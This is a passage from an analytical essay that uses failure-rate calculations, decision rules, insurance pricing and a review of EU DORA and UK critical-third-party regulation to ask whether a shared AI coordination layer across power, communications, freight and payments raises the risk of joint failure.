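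Real infrastructures depend on one another. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), by the EU's three agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, describes how the Iberian blackout affected finance. The data centres of large banks and insurers kept running on backup generators, but internet outages cut customers off from banking apps that still worked, and card terminals ran out of battery or lost their connection. Power, communications and payments all failed on the same day with no AI layer involved. Most financial firms were operating normally by the next day.

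The calculation also treats h as fixed, although it may rise when ordinary failures are common. *How connected is too connected?* (2019) describes a simulated production system in which adding links did no harm while each part was unlikely to fail, but could sharply raise the probability that the whole system collapsed when parts were less reliable. A layer that looked safe in a calm decade might have a much higher h during a war or a run of severe storms.

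### How each mechanism enters

Each effect of the layer changes the ordinary failure rate, h or J. The examples below use the inputs from the first calculation and treat each effect separately.

| Effect of the layer | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts demand or moves load in time | Ordinary failure rate | Falls from 0.04 to 0.02 |
| It is down 1% of the time, and the infrastructures run on local controls | Ordinary failure rate | Rises from 0.02 to 0.0202 |
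| It goes down once in 100 years, and the infrastructures stop without it | h | Rises by 0.01 |
| A flaw in a shared model stops all four controllers | h | Rises by 0.0005 if each controller fails once in 100 years and β is 0.05 |
| One wrong command or false signal in 1,000 years brings down all four | h | Rises by 0.001 |
| One in 100 ordinary failures spreads to the other three sectors | h | Rises by 0.0008 |
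| Restoration takes twice as long because staff have lost their manual skills | J | Doubles, which halves the break-even h |

The two rows on outages differ in what equipment does when it loses contact, as the smart-grid variants did. Without local controls, a rate of one outage in 100 years is five times the break-even h of 0.002.

The shared flaw, the wrong command and the spreading failures in the table would each be within the limit of 0.002 on their own, but together they bring h to 0.0023, which exceeds it. Reviewers who assessed each risk separately could therefore approve all three.

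With the layer, the four infrastructures have a combined 0.08 ordinary failures a year. If a share s of these spreads to all the other infrastructures, each failure that spreads causes a loss of J instead of 1, so the extra loss is 0.08 × s × (J − 1). The layer's benefit is 0.08, so it breaks even at s = 1/(J − 1). It does more harm than good if more than a third of failures spread when J is 4, or more than one in 39 when J is 40.

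Lowering J can be as useful as lowering h. If backup power, spare communications and restart drills cut J from 40 to 10, the break-even h rises from 0.002 to 0.008. These measures help regardless of what causes the joint failure, so designers don't have to identify the cause in advance.

### What operating records can show

An operator would soon learn whether the layer reduced minor incidents. Suppose the four infrastructures have 200 a year in total and the layer halves that number. The annual total would usually vary by about 14 by chance, so a year with only 100 would be clear evidence of a reduction.

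Severe failures are much rarer. Without the layer there would be about one every six years across the four infrastructures, and a single region would need about a century to confirm that the layer had halved their frequency. A hundred regions could confirm this in a year or two by combining their records. A single region would have to rely on minor incidents, which can mislead because, in some of the earlier simulations, measures that made severe cascades rarer also made small ones more common.

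Evidence about h accumulates even more slowly. The probability of seeing no joint failure in T years is (1 − h)^T, or about e^(−hT), which falls to 5 percent when hT is about 3. If no joint failure occurs in T years, the 95 percent upper bound on h is therefore about 3/T. After ten years without a joint failure, we could conclude only that h is probably below 0.3. Lowering the bound to 0.02 would take 150 years without one, and lowering it to 0.002 would take 1,500. Showing that the layer did not make joint failure more likely than it would be with four independent infrastructures would take 1.25 million years.

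Pooling helps less here than it does for ordinary failures. If 100 regions ran separate layers that failed independently, 15 years of operation would provide 1,500 years of evidence. But if they all ran the same model, one flaw could affect every region on the same day. For that kind of fault, 15 years of operation provides only 15 years of evidence, and the upper bound is 0.2. Updates shorten the record further, because if the vendor replaces the model every year, operators never have more than a year of experience with the version they are running.

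The failure of the euro area's main payment system on 27 February 2025 shows that a clean record proves little about future risk. The system for large payments was down for about 10 hours and the one for settling securities for about 8, which delayed some salaries and pensions. The European Supervisory Authorities attribute the outage to a storage fault that had never been observed in similar systems anywhere in the world.

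Failures that hit two of the four infrastructures would be more common than failures of all four, so they could give an earlier warning. Estimating h from them would still require a model of how failures spread, and the estimate would be only as accurate as that model.

### Data, simulations and guesses

The ordinary failure rate has the best data. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, and failures at suppliers and other third parties caused 29 percent of them. Most were far less severe than the failures in the calculation. Only 30 affected more than a million transactions, and fewer than 18 percent affected other financial firms. The reports are also not independent, because many small banks use the same suppliers, so one supplier's failure can produce dozens of reports. The reports can't be used to estimate the probability of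 0.04, but they could show whether a new system had changed the number of incidents.

Estimates of the layer's benefit come mostly from simulations. Halving the failure rate is plausible for a grid, but no comparable studies cover freight or payments.

Researchers have measured some ingredients of h, such as how often two language models make the same error on a test, but nobody has measured how often a shared model would fail in four sectors at once. Data on joint bank defaults are also insufficient, so *Quantifying the Impact of Leveraging and Diversification on Systemic Risk* (2013) calculates the probability that banks default together from each bank's own default probability and the correlation between their assets. An analyst could calculate h the same way, but would have to guess the correlation between a grid controller's failures and a port's.

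J is the weakest input. The cost data in the European report are poor even for single incidents. Almost 40 percent of incidents had no reported cost, about 10 percent cost less than €1,000, and firms left the field blank for another 15 percent. The authorities suspect that some firms wrongly left out staff time. A few firms entered dates in the field for money recovered.

The cost function in *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) suggests a formula for J. When its parameter s is above 1, banks that default together do more damage than the same number defaulting one at a time, for instance because other banks hoard cash and leave firms and households short. If m simultaneous failures cost m^s times as much as one, then J = 4^s. J is 4 when s is 1 and 16 when s is 2, and a J of 40 requires an s of about 2.7. No record of past failures covers all four sectors well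 enough to choose between these values.

### Which rule decides

People who agree on every number may still disagree about whether to accept the layer. The table compares three rules at J = 40.

| h | Expected loss (0.16 without the layer) | Joint failure once in | Rule: lower expected loss | Rule: joint failure at most once in 10,000 years | Rule: joint failure no more often than without the layer |
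|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.08 | 860,000 years | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0.00005 | 0.082 | 20,000 years | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 1,000 years | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 0.005 | 0.28 | 200 years | Reject | Reject | Reject |

A finance ministry comparing public projects might use expected loss. Under this rule, a loss of 40 is 40 times as bad as a loss of 1. That is reasonable if the country can absorb the loss, but not if the loss would leave it unable to recover.

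A safety regulator might prefer a cap on h. At h = 0.001, rejecting the layer means accepting 80 more severe single-sector failures every 1,000 years to avoid one joint failure. On expected loss alone, that would be worthwhile only if J were above 80. The regulator also could not verify the cap from operating records, because showing that h is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without a joint failure. In practice, the regulator would have to set requirements that inspectors can check, such as working local controls and staged updates.

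Uncertainty about h matters under the expected-loss rule because the rule uses the average estimate. Suppose experts think there is a 90 percent chance that h is 0.0001 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.03. The more likely value is well below the break-even point of 0.002, but the average is 0.0031, so the layer fails the test.

Insurance could turn the same risk into a price, but the result depends on how rare a disaster the insurer has to prepare for. Suppose one insurer covers all four infrastructures. It charges the expected loss plus 5 percent a year on its capital, and it must hold enough capital to pay all claims except in one year in 200. Take h = 0.001 and J = 40 again:

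- Without the layer, two or more failures occur in 0.9 percent of years, so the insurer needs capital of 2. The price is 0.16 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.26.
- With the layer, losses exceed 1 in only 0.33 percent of years, so capital of 1 is enough. The price falls to 0.12 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.17, although a joint failure would bankrupt the insurer.
- If the insurer must be able to pay except in one year in 2,000, it still needs only 2 without the layer but 40 with it. The price with the layer becomes 0.12 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.12, eight times the price without it.

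Four separate insurers would miss the risk of joint failure. If each pays out 1 when its own client fails, each sees the annual probability of a claim drop from 0.04 to 0.021 and can offer a discount for using the layer. The discount would strengthen the owners' existing incentive to ignore joint failure. A reinsurer that covered all four insurers would have a reason to object.

### How regulators assess shared providers

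Financial regulators have recently begun to supervise technology companies that many firms rely on. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities chose the first providers to supervise. They collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed each provider's importance to the financial system, the functions it supports and how easily firms could replace it. Providers could contest the assessment before the final decision. The November 2025 list has 19 companies, including cloud services, data centres, network operators and suppliers of financial software, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025).

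Britain's regime started later. Its first four "critical third parties", the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, came under supervision on 13 July 2026. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the total to remain small. The Bank of England and two other regulators can demand information, assess a provider's resilience and enforce rules written for these companies, while EU supervisors examine a provider's risk management and make recommendations to it.

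The criteria for designating providers mostly concern J, because they cover how many firms would suffer and how hard it would be to switch. Supervision after designation focuses more on h, through reviews of how a provider manages its risks. Neither regime sets a maximum probability of joint failure.

According to Libnanews' *Banks*, the European Central Bank will also examine in 2027–29 whether banks can maintain or restore critical functions if a cloud supplier fails. That ability would reduce J whatever the cause of the failure. In both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

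The rules fit outages better than shared mistakes. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services provided to financial firms. A cloud outage is clearly a failure of resilience, but a model that stayed available and led every bank to make the same bad trade may not count as one.

AI developers are still mostly outside these regimes, except where a designated cloud company also sells models. A UK parliamentary committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime*, 2026). The European authorities' July 2026 statement on frontier AI addresses financial firms and creates no new legal duties for AI providers (Mondaq, *Frontier AI And DORA*). The European Commission plans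 to ask the authorities in 2027 for advice on DORA's scope and criteria for designating providers (Mondaq, *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027*).

Both regimes cover several parts of finance, but they cover a provider only for its services to finance. If the same cloud company also runs software for a port and a power grid, a test under either regime could trace a fault's effects on banks but not on the port or the grid. Other authorities may run exercises that span several sectors, but the probability h in the calculation concerns failures outside the financial regulators' remit. As a first step, power companies, ports and phone networks could keep registers of technology contracts like those of EU banks. Comparing the registers would show which suppliers all four sectors share, even if nobody could yet estimate how likely those suppliers are to fail.
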